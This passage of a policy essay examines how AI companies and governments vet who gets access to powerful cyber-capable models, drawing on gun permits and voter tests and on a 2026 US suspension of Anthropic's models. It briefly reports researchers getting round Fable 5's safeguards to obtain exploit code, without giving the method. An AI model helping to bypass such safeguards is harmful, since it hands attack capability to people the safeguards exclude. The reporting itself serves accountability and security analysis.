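Smith objects that discretion lets officials refuse people out of favouritism, bias or dislike. His best example is Martin Luther King, who asked an Alabama sheriff for permission to carry a pistol in early 1956, after someone had bombed his house and while he was receiving constant threats. The law allowed a permit for anyone with "good reason to fear an injury", but King did not get one. If a bombing didn't count as a good reason, the phrase placed no real limit on the sheriff.

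New York's response to *Bruen* shows how officials can lose discretion under one criterion and regain it through another. The state could no longer ask why an applicant needed a gun, so it expanded its test of the applicant's character. Applicants had to attend an interview, give four references, provide contact details for close family, and list their social media accounts from the previous three years. Officials then judged their "character, temperament and judgement". An AI company that dropped one vague criterion could also regain discretion through another, so an auditor needs to read the new rules and track refusals after they change.

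People who care about discrimination disagree about shall-issue laws. Harawa (2024) recounts in *The Second Amendment's Racial Justice Complexities* that, in the *Bruen* litigation, public defenders attacked New York's law on racial justice grounds while civil rights organisations defended it on the same grounds. A fairer way of issuing permits can still be bad policy if the thing permitted is dangerous enough.

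*Bruen* also depends on a constitutional right to carry a gun, and there is no such right to use a model that writes exploits. A private company is free to use more judgement than a sheriff, and it sometimes has good reason to. For example, a small testing firm might meet every published condition for Red Team Access, but a reviewer notices that the client that supplied its reference was founded in the same week as the firm and shares its address. A list of conditions is unlikely to cover this, so a strict shall-issue rule would force the gatekeeper to let the firm in.

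This kind of judgement can be audited. The gatekeeper could admit every applicant who meets the listed conditions unless one reviewer writes down a specific fact that counts against the applicant and a second reviewer agrees. The shared address is such a fact, but "not a good fit for the programme" is not. Under this rule, the sheriff in Alabama would have had to explain in writing why he found that a man whose house had just been bombed had no reason to be afraid.

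### Refusals in New Jersey

New Jersey has published some data on its permits, which show why a log is useful and how easily officials can make one useless. State law lists objective grounds for refusal, such as a criminal conviction, but also lets police refuse people whose character they judge unsuitable. DiFilippo (2025), in *New Jersey gun-rights advocates target racial disparities in carry permit denials*, reports that police received almost 77,000 applications between *Bruen* and the end of May 2025 and refused 400 of them, or about 0.5%.

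John Petrolino, a firearms instructor who writes about gun rights, analysed the state's figures and found that police refused Black applicants for subjective reasons at twice the rate of white applicants. Researchers at the non-profit Rise Against Hate also found disproportionate refusals of Hispanic applicants. They noted that everyone in the comparison had already passed the same screening for a firearm identity card, which makes it harder to explain the gap with differences in people's records.

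This evidence is suggestive but limited. Petrolino opposes the restrictions he studied, and carry permits have conditions that the identity card does not. The researchers also name the three counties with the widest gaps, but 400 refusals across New Jersey's 21 counties average about 19 per county, so a few decisions could change a county's ranking.

The attorney general's office could settle some of these doubts by recording specific reasons for refusals. Its figures place over two thirds of the refusals under two vague headings, one for risks to the public's health, safety or welfare and the other for "other disapproval reasons". Police in Paterson refused Mahmoud Ramadan after he had pestered them and the mayor about their slow handling of his application. South Toms River refused Sharon Palombi because of her past contact with the police, though that contact was as the victim of a crime.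 Both successfully challenged the decisions, but Ramadan said he lost a job in armed security because of the refusal. Readers could not tell from the state's published categories that these cases differed from the refusal of someone dangerous.

The four-fifths rule would have missed the gap, because police approved nearly everyone. Refusal rates also leave out people who never apply, as in Red River Parish. New Jersey received about 50 carry applications a month before *Bruen* and about 1,500 a month in the 20 months after it, according to News From The States' *Gun carry permit requests soared in New Jersey*. Some of the new applicants probably did not meet the old requirement to show need, while others may have met it but expected a refusal anyway. Either way, a study of refusals under the old law would have missed most of the people that law kept from carrying a gun.

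### What Anthropic and OpenAI promise applicants

OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026) describes a goal close to shall-issue licensing. The company said it wanted "clear, objective criteria and methods" and mechanisms that avoid "arbitrarily deciding who gets access". It planned to rely more on automation and less on manual decisions. It also did not think it was practical or appropriate "to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

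When a test is automated, nobody can pick a harder question for an applicant they dislike, as Louisiana's registrars could. But a program can repeat the same mistake thousands of times, and if it refuses applicants without explanation, people outside the company can't notice the mistake.

OpenAI's other criteria for cyber access have been closer to "may issue". It has been interested in applicants who can strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem. This resembles New York's "proper cause" requirement, because even a harmless applicant has to show something special. In the same terms, OpenAI guarded against one kind of favouritism by stating that a purchase or commercial contract would not by itself guarantee access to GPT-5.5-Cyber.

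OpenAI tells the individuals it refuses very little. Its current guidance says they may try again if the verification page offers another attempt, and that support staff cannot override the decision or provide details about the checks. But a support reply in the OpenAI forum thread *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success* said that verification "does not support retries or appeals".

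The applicant in that thread said that Anthropic had approved them at once for its own programme, and that OpenAI had approved a colleague on the same team after a few attempts on different devices. These are the applicant's own claims, and the colleague's evidence may have been different. But if the account is accurate, the choice of phone may have mattered more than anything about the person using it, and the applicant had no way to find out whether it did.

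Anthropic tells applicants much more about what to submit. It lists acceptable evidence and asks that the name on each document match the applicant's. But meeting the listed conditions doesn't guarantee approval, so the programme is a may-issue system, though with an unusually detailed list. Anthropic no longer publishes its reasons for turning organisations away.

Anthropic does not promise to explain a refusal or hear an appeal. Applicants can download a copy of what they submitted and may reapply after seven days, preferably with stronger evidence. This helps a firm that knows why it was refused, but one that doesn't might pay for a third tester to take an exam when the actual problem was a certificate in the company's old name. While Anthropic reviews an application for a higher tier, it grants any lower tier the applicant qualifies for.

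A chance to reapply isn't enough when the gatekeeper has misunderstood the evidence, because the applicant may send the same evidence again and get the same answer. An AI company that offered no appeals would be assuming that it makes almost no factual errors. That is hard to believe, given the successful appeals in the US programme that controls access to dangerous pathogens and the failure rates of commercial identity checks.

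### When access disappears

Losing access can do more damage than never getting it. A small firm may have hired staff and signed contracts expecting to keep using the model, or may be halfway through testing a hospital's network when its account stops working.

Anthropic says it may review, narrow or withdraw access at any time "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. It does not claim a right to remove people without a violation, but it alone decides whether one has occurred. Anthropic also limits the number of approved users. If an organisation using Claude Console exceeds the limit in one of the upper tiers, all its workspaces lose access until the number falls. Unlike with a policy violation, the organisation can check the count itself and fix the problem quickly.

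OpenAI is similarly clear when someone loses individual approval because their plan or account security changed. It directs them to a page showing which requirement they no longer meet. However, correcting the problem doesn't automatically restore access, and OpenAI may still reject the new application.

Users can also lose access through the company's own fault. On or around 19 August 2026, users began to report in *Trusted Access for Cyber disappeared from my account*, another thread on OpenAI's forum, that they had lost Daybreak Blue. Several said they had received no notice. A reply on the company's behalf attributed the loss to "a technical issue" affecting a limited set of users, said that OpenAI had emailed them, and told them to verify again.

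Some users said this didn't work. One said they lost access after more than a month, reapplied on support's advice, and were then told the account was ineligible. According to this user, support confirmed the technical issue but said it could neither restore the earlier result nor change the new one. Another reported three failed attempts, after which they could no longer start the process from the page. Forum threads attract people with problems, so we can't tell from this one how many affected users regained access without trouble.

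OpenAI now says in its guidance that it corrected a problem in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts, and regards this as "our error". This could describe two different events. The fault may have approved people who had not passed the proper checks, in which case some of the later refusals were correct. Or the repair may have removed people who had qualified, in which case the refusals were a second mistake. OpenAI could clarify this by publishing how many accounts fell into each group, without naming anyone or revealing how its checks work.

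A gatekeeper needs the power to suspend an account immediately and without warning if someone seems to be using it to attack a hospital. Suspension ends the emergency, so the gatekeeper can then explain within a few days what it saw and let someone who did not make the decision hear the user's reply. The log might show, for example, that the user had the hospital's written permission.

### What has to stay secret

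Publishing every detail of the rules would help impostors. If an automated monitor flagged accounts that asked for more than 40 exploits a day, a criminal who knew the limit would ask for no more than 40. A forger who knew the exact score a face check requires could keep adjusting a fake until it passed. Reasons for decisions can gradually reveal the same information, because someone who applies every week gets up to 52 answers a year and can change one detail each time.

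This argument justifies hiding some details, but it is a poor reason to hide the conditions of entry. If the published rules require a certificate and the gatekeeper confirms it with the issuer, an impostor must still earn or steal one. The requirement is useful because it is hard to meet. An attacker who knows a daily threshold, however, can avoid it without effort. Skilled criminals such as the BlackCat conspirators could have met many published conditions honestly, but secrecy would hardly have stopped them either.

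A refused applicant may also need only a small part of what the gatekeeper knows. In *Trusted Access for Cyber Failed Verification after Persona verification*, a user reports that OpenAI's system marked their verification as failed after they completed an identity check run by an outside company, Persona. The user says they recorded the data that passed between their browser and OpenAI. They asked only whether the result OpenAI had stored matched Persona's, not for approval or the reason, and said that a simple confirmation would be a complete answer. By this account, support kept replying that it couldn't override results or disclose reasons.

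Answering that question would not reveal a threshold to criminals. The answer matters because OpenAI invites users to contact support about technical faults but not to contest refusals, and a user who sees only "failed" can't tell which has happened. In *Possible bug in ChatGPT Cyber verification*, another user describes passing the check, losing approval after letting a paid plan lapse, and then failing with the same identity details. OpenAI may have changed its requirements in the meantime, or its system may have made a mistake.

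How much a person should see depends on who they are:

| Information | Public | Refused applicant | Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions of entry and accepted evidence | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Which condition the applicant failed | Totals only | Yes | Yes |
| Whether the company stored the identity result correctly | Error rates only | Yes | Yes |
| Fraud signals and exact thresholds | No | No | Yes |
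| Information from a police investigation | No | No | Yes, with security clearance if necessary |

Some refusals will therefore come without a full explanation. American law forbids banks from telling customers they have been reported for suspicious transactions, since the warning could help a criminal escape. An AI company in a similar position could tell the applicant that the ground for refusal is confidential, and show the file to an auditor. It should also publish how often it does this. If confidential grounds accounted for two thirds of refusals, they would have become a catch-all like New Jersey's "other disapproval reasons".

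Limiting the number of attempts is a reasonable defence against probing, but a permanent block after the third would also shut out honest people whose documents scan badly, for example because they have an old camera. They need a slower route, such as a video call or a visit to a notary, which an impostor would find hard to repeat every week.

### Designing an audit

An audit starts with a log of every application. The gatekeeper should record the evidence it received, the version of the rules in force at the time, the result of each check, a code for the reason and how long the check took. A useful code refers to something another person could verify, such as "certificate not in the issuer's registry". "Other" should be rare enough that an auditor can read every case filed under it. The log should also include withdrawn and unfinished applications, because a confusing form can exclude people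 without any reviewer refusing them.

A well-kept log can still record wrong decisions, so an independent examiner should then re-mark a sample, using the same evidence and rules but without seeing the original decisions. If refusals are rare, it is better to sample refusals and approvals separately, because a random sample of all applications would contain too few refusals. At New Jersey's rate, 200 random files would contain about one. The two samples should be mixed so that the examiner can't guess which applications were refused.

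High agreement between reviewer and examiner can be less impressive than it looks. If each approves 80% of applications at random, they will agree 68% of the time by luck:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Agreement on 90% of files would then represent about 69% of the possible improvement over chance, a measure called Cohen's kappa. If an examiner would have approved 12 applicants in a sample of 100 refusals, the true share of doubtful refusals could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 20%. A larger sample would narrow that range. Re-marking also can't detect a bad rule that both people apply faithfully.

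An auditor can test whether a trait affects decisions by submitting paired applications that differ only in that trait. For example, two firms might have identical certificates, references and histories, but one is registered in Texas and the other in Kenya. If reviewers treat the two applications differently, the cause is either the country of registration or chance.

Ruling out chance takes a surprising number of applications. If p₁ and p₂ are the refusal rates the auditor wants to tell apart, the number needed in each group is roughly:

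n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5% when there is no real difference (the significance level). The 0.84 gives the audit an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists (its power). For refusal rates of 20% and 30%:

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.21) / 0.01 ≈ 290

Smaller differences need far more:

| Refusal rates to tell apart | Applications needed in each group |
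|---|---|
| 20% and 30% | About 290 |
| 20% and 25% | About 1,090 |
| 1% and 2% | About 2,310 |
| 0.5% and 1% | About 4,660 |

The formula treats the two groups as independent, so it tends to overstate how many matched pairs are needed. Fewer than 100 pairs might be enough to detect a difference between rates of 20% and 30% if reviewers gave both members of nearly every pair the same answer except where the trait changed the decision, but the auditor can't know in advance whether they will. The auditor should also choose the traits before testing, because testing ten traits that have no effect would give about a 40% chance of at least one false alarm.

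Where refusals are as rare as in New Jersey, paired applications are impractical and the log is the better tool, since tens of thousands of people have already applied. But the applicants in the log differ in many ways at once. Paired applications isolate a single trait, so they are most useful where refusals are common and reviewers exercise judgement.

Paired applications are also hard to run, because an auditor can't send fake passports to a company that checks passports. With the company's consent, the auditor could instead add altered files to the reviewers' queue after the identity stage, without telling the reviewers which files they were. At two hours a file, 580 test applications would take one reviewer about seven months, so the company would need extra staff to avoid delaying real applicants. Testing the identity check requires volunteers with real documents, as in the American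 study of five commercial products.

Anthropic's Specialized Access may never attract enough applicants for any of these statistics. A programme that refuses 15 organisations a year can have an independent examiner read all 15 files. The examiner would need permission to see the secret signals and the authority to make the company reopen a case.

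## Who controls the test

A gatekeeper that writes its own rules can favour its friends without breaking them, so an auditor who checks only whether it followed the rules will miss this. Gibbons distinguishes two ways people take over a public institution for their own ends. In selection capture, the people who control a test use it to admit their supporters and keep out their rivals. In interest-group capture, an organised group, often the regulated industry, bends the rules for its own gain. Such groups succeed partly because they follow the subject closely, while most citizens have little reason to spend time on it.

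Selection capture can lead to interest-group capture. An epistocracy might resist lobbyists better than a democracy does, because well-informed voters would notice when a politician served a lobbyist. It would lose this advantage if the governing party picked voters for their loyalty. AI vetting has a similar weakness. Approved users know best what a restricted model can do and how the company treats its customers, but they could lose their accounts if they complain.

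Many critics of epistocracy think selection capture is almost inevitable. The law professor Ilya Somin points out that a government would have to choose the exam's questions, their weights and the pass mark, and could tilt each choice towards its own voters. The philosopher Justin Klocksiem predicts that officials would use an exam to stop ethnic minorities and other vulnerable people from voting, as Southern registrars did. The political theorist Samuel Bagg adds that opposition parties would need money to coach their supporters, which could make them more dependent on rich donors.

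### Gibbons's reply

Gibbons thinks these critics overstate the danger. Even if one party wrote the exam alone, cared only about power and faced rivals who refused to cooperate, it would still have to get past the courts. American judges have sometimes struck down gerrymanders, electoral maps designed to favour one group, when race drove the design, and they could strike down a rigged exam on similar grounds.

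The opposition can also adapt. To rig the exam, the governing party needs questions that its own supporters answer better than other people do. It can find them in surveys of political knowledge, but its rivals can use the same surveys to predict the questions and teach their supporters the answers, or even pay them to learn. If both sides did this, voters might become better informed, though Bagg doubts the coaching would improve them much.

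Gibbons admits that both defences are limited. Judges may side with the government or decline to hear the case, as the Supreme Court did in 2019 with electoral maps drawn to favour a party rather than a race. A government that loses in court can write a subtler exam. Coaching is harder than rigging, because the governing party only has to select people who already know the answers, while its rivals have to persuade busy people to study. In the 1950s and 1960s, activists ran citizenship schools that taught Black Southerners to pass literacy tests, but registrars could still fail graduates by choosing a harder passage.

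Gibbons ends the reply by arguing that other institutions face the same danger. A government that restricts misinformation can punish its opponents' falsehoods and ignore its allies'. One that controls immigration can admit people who are likely to vote for it, and one that sets taxes can drive hostile voters out of the area. Gibbons concludes that if the risk of capture rules out voter exams, it may rule out some of these powers too.

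A critic could answer that capturing an exam is worse because voting is a basic right. Gibbons replies that free speech is also a basic right, and that some philosophers count freedom of association and economic liberty as basic rights too. Exams may also be no easier to capture, because they are so controversial that people would watch them closely, whereas a government can manipulate taxes or border controls while appearing to conduct ordinary business.

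The reply shows that a risk of capture is not enough to condemn an institution. It does less to defend voter exams, because a state can hardly function without taxes but can hold elections without an exam, so the same risk may not be worth taking. Vetting people for access to the most dangerous AI capabilities seems easier to defend on this ground than a voter exam, since giving everyone access could be disastrous. But vetting customers also looks like ordinary business, so it attracts less of the suspicion that would help protect voters from a captured exam.

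### Whether refused applicants have these defences

Courts offer less protection to people refused by a private company than to people refused by a government. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) analyses how opponents could challenge a government licensing scheme for AI models under the First Amendment, administrative law and the Fourteenth Amendment. The constitutional arguments apply to governments, so a customer whom Anthropic turns away generally can't use them against Anthropic. A rival might have a claim under competition law, but companies are mostly free to choose their customers.

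Coaching helps when the criteria are public and learnable, as with an OSCP certificate, but it can't give applicants connections in government. Refused applicants also have no equivalent of an opposition party to organise them. They live in different countries, mostly don't know of one another, and may not know why they failed. An open-source software foundation could organise some of them, for instance by applying on behalf of volunteers who maintain important code.

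Unlike voters, they can sometimes turn to a competing gatekeeper, but this defence fails if a government puts pressure on every company at once.

### Favouring customers and partners

AI companies already have enough influence over the security industry to make favouritism worthwhile. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* reports that organisations lobbied Anthropic for two months for access to Mythos Preview, and that the company then extended access to more than 200 companies and governments. Security firms, which used to compete through their staff, data and infrastructure, now also need access to the right model.

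A company could abuse this position by approving a large customer that fails a requirement, or by refusing a start-up whose product competes with its own. Such favouritism may be hard to detect, because a favoured partner can also be a useful defender. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) names Apple, Google, Cisco, Nvidia and Microsoft among the firms in Project Glasswing. Anthropic sells its models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, so it has a commercial reason to please them. Both also make software that billions of people use, which is a good reason to let them look for its flaws first.

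Google, one of the partners, develops competing AI models, so Anthropic has not shut out all its rivals. To detect subtler favouritism, an auditor would have to compare the partners with equally qualified applicants who had no business relationship with Anthropic.

### Approved firms that raise the barrier

Firms that have passed a test may want it to become harder. George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argued that industries generally obtain regulation for their own benefit, and that one of the main things they want from the state is control over the entry of competitors. They often get it because the gains go to a few firms while the costs are spread among many people. Suppose a stricter rule would earn 200 approved security firms $50,000 a year each and cost 20,000 excluded testers $1,000 each. The testers would lose $20 million and the firms would gain $10 million,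 but each firm would have 50 times as much reason to lobby as each tester.

*North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015) shows what can happen when incumbents run the licensing body. Six of the board's eight members were practising dentists elected by other dentists. Dentists complained to the board about beauticians and others who whitened teeth for less money, and most of the complaints were more about price than injuries. State law did not specify whether whitening counted as dentistry. The competitors left the market after the board sent at least 47 official letters telling them to stop, many of which warned that practising dentistry without a licence was a crime.

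The board argued that competition law did not apply to it because it was a state agency. The Supreme Court disagreed by six votes to three. It held that a board controlled by people who work in the market it regulates is exempt only if the state actively supervises it. The supervisor must examine the substance of the board's decisions, have the power to veto or change them, and not work in the market. Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that the board was plainly a state agency and that judges would struggle to tell which agencies an industry had captured.

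Security firms could do the same thing through an industry committee that sets access rules. The committee might raise a requirement for two certified testers to five, then require a decade in business, plausibly citing safety each time. Existing users would lose nothing if they could keep their access without meeting the new rule. Experienced testers know which skills prevent accidents, so a committee without any of them would probably write a worse test, but giving them a controlling vote is dangerous.

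### The restrictions of June 2026

A government that controls access can use that control to reward allies or punish critics. In June 2026 the US government gained far more influence over who could use the strongest models. The stated reasons were mainly about security.

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models are "covered frontier models", based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. Officials were to design a voluntary framework with developers, under which a developer could give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government and the developer would choose those partners together.

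The order did not authorise compulsory licensing or create new rights that anyone could enforce in court. It directed officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain security tools, including these models where appropriate. Government involvement could therefore widen access for defenders whom companies might neglect. The law firm Ropes & Gray warned in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the voluntary arrangements could become requirements in practice.

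Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable 5 had strong safeguards for public use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to Glasswing partners. Three days later, the government ordered Anthropic to bar all foreign nationals from both, including the company's own foreign employees. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) cites a US official as saying the order came from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

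The government feared that people could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic later tested other models and found that weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tried could produce the same exploit demonstration.

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted the law to set out a process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic had an obvious interest in restoring access to its product. But Alex Stamos, a security expert at Stanford who also works for an AI security company, reached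 a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risks beyond those other public models already posed, according to the Winnipeg Free Press' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review*.

These tests don't fully answer the government's worry. The first people to find a gap in a very strong model's safeguards may not extract everything it exposes. Anthropic replied that the gap was narrow and that no tester had found a way to unlock the model's abilities broadly. Officials may have needed a few days to check this, which could justify a short suspension but is a poor excuse for not telling the company what the concern was.

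On 26 June the government partly reversed its decision. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners", while Fable 5 stayed offline. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) reports that around 100 organisations regained access. Restoring Mythos 5 first, although it was the less restricted model, made some sense if officials trusted its vetted users more than they trusted the safeguards on Fable 5, the public model.

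The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of customers at the government's request. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) describes them as partners "whose participation has been shared with the government", which might mean only that officials saw a list. But The Next Web (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the government approved access customer by customer. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026) put the number of customers at roughly 20, none of whom OpenAI had named.

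OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it kept the best tools from defenders and other users. Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, objected that officials were choosing who got access company by company, with no law, process or oversight.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called the outcome a "fragile truce". Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to future models, rapid reports of serious bypasses, and computing power for testing and research. GPT-5.6 Sol became generally available on 9 July, after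 the administration approved a broad release (Quartz, 2026). At that time, Mythos 5 was still limited to a narrow set of American organisations. Since October, Anthropic has also offered Mythos models to individuals through its lowest tier.

*The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the voluntary framework was ready by 1 August, but that the White House would not disclose what it contained or who had seen it. Officials previewed it to selected technology companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework, but it had not done so by 10 September, when CBS News published *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

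### Security or favouritism

The administration may have had a motive to punish Anthropic. The company had sought limits on military use of its models, and in March the Pentagon declared it a supply-chain risk. Trump told federal agencies to stop using Claude, and Anthropic sued. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a hands-off role in the June talks. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that this had helped reduce friction, but an applicant's chances should not depend on who represents them.

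Other facts fit a security explanation better. The government also restricted OpenAI, which had no comparable public feud with it. The evidence against Fable 5 came from Amazon, which helps fund Anthropic and provides its computing, so it had little reason to invent a problem. Officials allowed both models back after Anthropic changed its safeguards. If they had only wanted to hurt the company, they could have kept the models offline longer.

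Anthropic lost all its users of the two models, while OpenAI could still serve about 20 customers. The two cases are hard to compare because Anthropic had already released its models, while OpenAI negotiated before launch, after seeing what happened to Anthropic. Showing selection capture would require knowing which customers officials approved, which they refused, and whether political loyalty explained the difference. Without those names, the June events are weak evidence of capture.

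They are much stronger evidence that capture would have been easy. As far as outsiders could see, approval had no written standard, no open records and no independent appeal, and the same three gaps helped make Louisiana's voter test easy to abuse. An official could have favoured a donor's company without the public noticing. The Center for Humane Technology's *Who Should Control AI* asks how comfortable people should be when one company or one government can veto access for millions.

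The aftermath also gave large companies a chance to shape the rules. Anthropic began drafting a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners for judging how serious a bypass is. The standard would score how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily they can find it. These criteria are sensible, and Anthropic invited other developers to join. But Anthropic, whose product the government had suspended, was helping to choose the standard for future suspensions. If Anthropic's tests were right, Amazon's finding would score low on the first criterion.

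The Washington Examiner's *How Anthropic lost a battle but could win the war* calls the government's action rushed, opaque and legally dubious, and suggests that Anthropic may eventually benefit. Established developers can afford staff to negotiate with officials, so a demanding review process may hurt their smaller rivals more. The government could also have a conflict of interest. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, confirmed in July that the company was still discussing a possible government stake. A government that owned part of OpenAI could profit from delaying Anthropic's releases, even if the reviewing officials were honest.

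### Remedies and the routes they block

Favouritism is harder when different people write the test and apply it. A public body could set the criteria with advice from security experts, certifiers could assess applicants, and a tribunal could hear appeals. The AI company would still decide what to build, but it could no longer refuse a rival's application by itself. The tribunal should meet the conditions the Supreme Court set for supervising the dental board. It should review the substance of a refusal, be able to reverse it, and have no financial interest in the result.

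This separation achieves little if one politician can dismiss everyone involved, as Louisiana's governor and his allies could dismiss registrars. Fixed terms would help where the law allows them to limit a president's power to dismiss officials. Separate bodies are also slower, which matters to a hospital during an attack. A certifier should therefore be able to grant temporary access before the full review.

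Several independent certifiers would stop any one of them from shutting an applicant out. But if one approval is enough, applicants can keep trying until they find a lenient certifier. Take the earlier example of a check that catches 90% of malicious applicants and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. With three certifiers whose mistakes are independent, the chance of getting past at least one of them is:

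1 − 0.9³ ≈ 27% for an attacker

1 − 0.05³ ≈ 99.99% for a harmless applicant

The attacker's chance of passing has risen from 10%, but assigning each applicant to a certifier at random and allowing one second opinion would limit it to 19%. Only 1 in 400 harmless applicants would fail both times. In practice, certifiers would share some evidence and repeat some of each other's mistakes, so more harmless applicants than this would fail twice.

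Approvals, entry requirements and emergency restrictions can all have expiry dates. If approvals expire, existing users have to meet any new rule themselves, so they have less reason to ask for a pointless one. A large firm may still support an expensive rule that it can afford and its smaller competitors can't, so entry requirements should expire too, perhaps after two years, unless those who wrote them show that they have prevented accidents.

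Expiry dates are most useful as a check on governments. Suppose an emergency restriction lapsed every seven days unless officials gave a judge their evidence, in private if it was classified. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so officials would have had to justify them twice. They might well have succeeded the first time, while they were still investigating Amazon's report. By the second time, Anthropic could have presented its tests of other models.

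Published statistics expose favouritism but don't prevent it. A company could report approval rates for its partners and for other applicants who submitted similar evidence. If it had only 20 customers, these rates would reveal very little, and it would be better to publish the customers' names, except where doing so would help attackers choose a target.

Finally, the body that writes the test could reserve seats for people the test is likely to exclude, such as freelancers, volunteer maintainers, small utilities and defenders in poorer countries. They would notice when a rule required something that only large firms have. A single seat would change few votes, as with the one consumer seat on North Carolina's dental board. A stronger rule would require at least half of these members to support any increase in an entry requirement. They could vote on it without seeing fraud signals or other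 secrets.

| Remedy | Company favours partners | Approved firms raise barriers | Government favours allies | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate bodies | Blocks it if the company controls none of them | Blocks it if approved firms lack a majority | Helps only if officials can't dismiss the members | Slow decisions |
| Several certifiers | Blocks a refusal by one certifier | Little effect if all apply the same rules | Little effect if the government can pressure them all | Applicants look for the most lenient |
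| Expiry dates | Little effect | Makes pointless rules costly to incumbents | Forces officials to justify restrictions | Renewal can become routine |
| Published statistics | Exposes it | Exposes falling approval rates | Exposes it if the customers are named | Someone else has to act on them |
| Seats for people likely to be refused | Some effect on the rules, little on single cases | Blocks it if they can veto new requirements | Little effect | Hard to choose fair representatives |

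The government route is the hardest to block, because a government can pressure companies without issuing a formal order. OpenAI limited its June release in response to a request, so there may have been no decision for a judge to review. A law could require officials to put every such request in writing and send it to the tribunal within a few days. But companies that wanted to stay on good terms with the government might still comply with a phone call, and the customers they refused might never learn about the call.

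## Alternatives to testing the user

A company or a government can capture a test, and honest applicants can fail it. Testing is therefore hard to justify if something less intrusive protects people equally well. A gatekeeper could instead give everyone access, refuse everyone, control what users do, or choose among applicants by lot.

### Open access

The AI researcher Jeremy Howard made an early case for openness in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), when governments were considering licences for developers of powerful models. He argues that full use of a very powerful model gives people far more power than access through a restricted service. In his view, people who want that power will train their own model, steal one, or seek jobs at the companies and agencies that control it, so the restriction would leave the technology with the rich and the unscrupulous.

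Howard adds that most people would use such models to create and protect. He would make people liable for harmful uses and secure the places where harm happens, such as chemical laboratories. He was writing about licences for developers, but his argument also applies to access tiers, since they give approved users a less restricted model than everyone else.

Joshua Saxe, who writes about AI and security, argues in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (2026) that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and can check their own software before releasing it. Skilled attackers can already break into almost any organisation without AI, so defenders may have more to gain from AI. Saxe also expects attackers to avoid closed models, which run on the developer's computers, because the developer can watch and block them. He therefore wants closed models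 to be widely available, with monitoring and a rapid response to abuse. He also wants American companies to publish stronger open-weight models.

Another defender of open models, Nathan Lambert, has become less confident. In early October 2026 he wrote that the world would have been more or less fine if Claude Mythos had leaked in April as an open-weight model. He noted that GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had since reached the same level, with little public sign of serious harm. A wave of reports of critical software flaws followed, which some people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his earlier view but admits he is nervous about it. The wave does not prove him wrong, because finding a flaw is only one step in an attack and many of the October reports came with repairs.

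The main weakness of open access is that outnumbering attackers doesn't always help defenders. Perrigo (2026) reports in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei fears cyber and biological attacks in which the attacker has a structural advantage. This worry is strongest in biology, because nobody can update people's immune systems overnight the way a company can update a browser. Liability also does little there, since a person who started a pandemic could never compensate the victims.

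Publishing a model is also irreversible. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that users can remove an open-weight model's safeguards and run copies where nobody can monitor them. A gatekeeper, however, can quickly lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary. This is a good reason to begin with a restriction if a capability might kill thousands of people, but a much weaker reason if the capability mostly helps people analyse old malware.

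### Refusing everyone

Some activities are off limits to every customer, however well qualified. Besides extortion, election interference and the others mentioned earlier, Anthropic prohibits causing physical damage and refuses any request with a stated malicious intent. Such a rule treats everyone equally, so nobody can complain that a competitor got what they were denied, and it requires no judgement of anyone's skill or honesty. It also suits capabilities such as making a virus more contagious, because hardly any private user has a need for them that could outweigh the risk.

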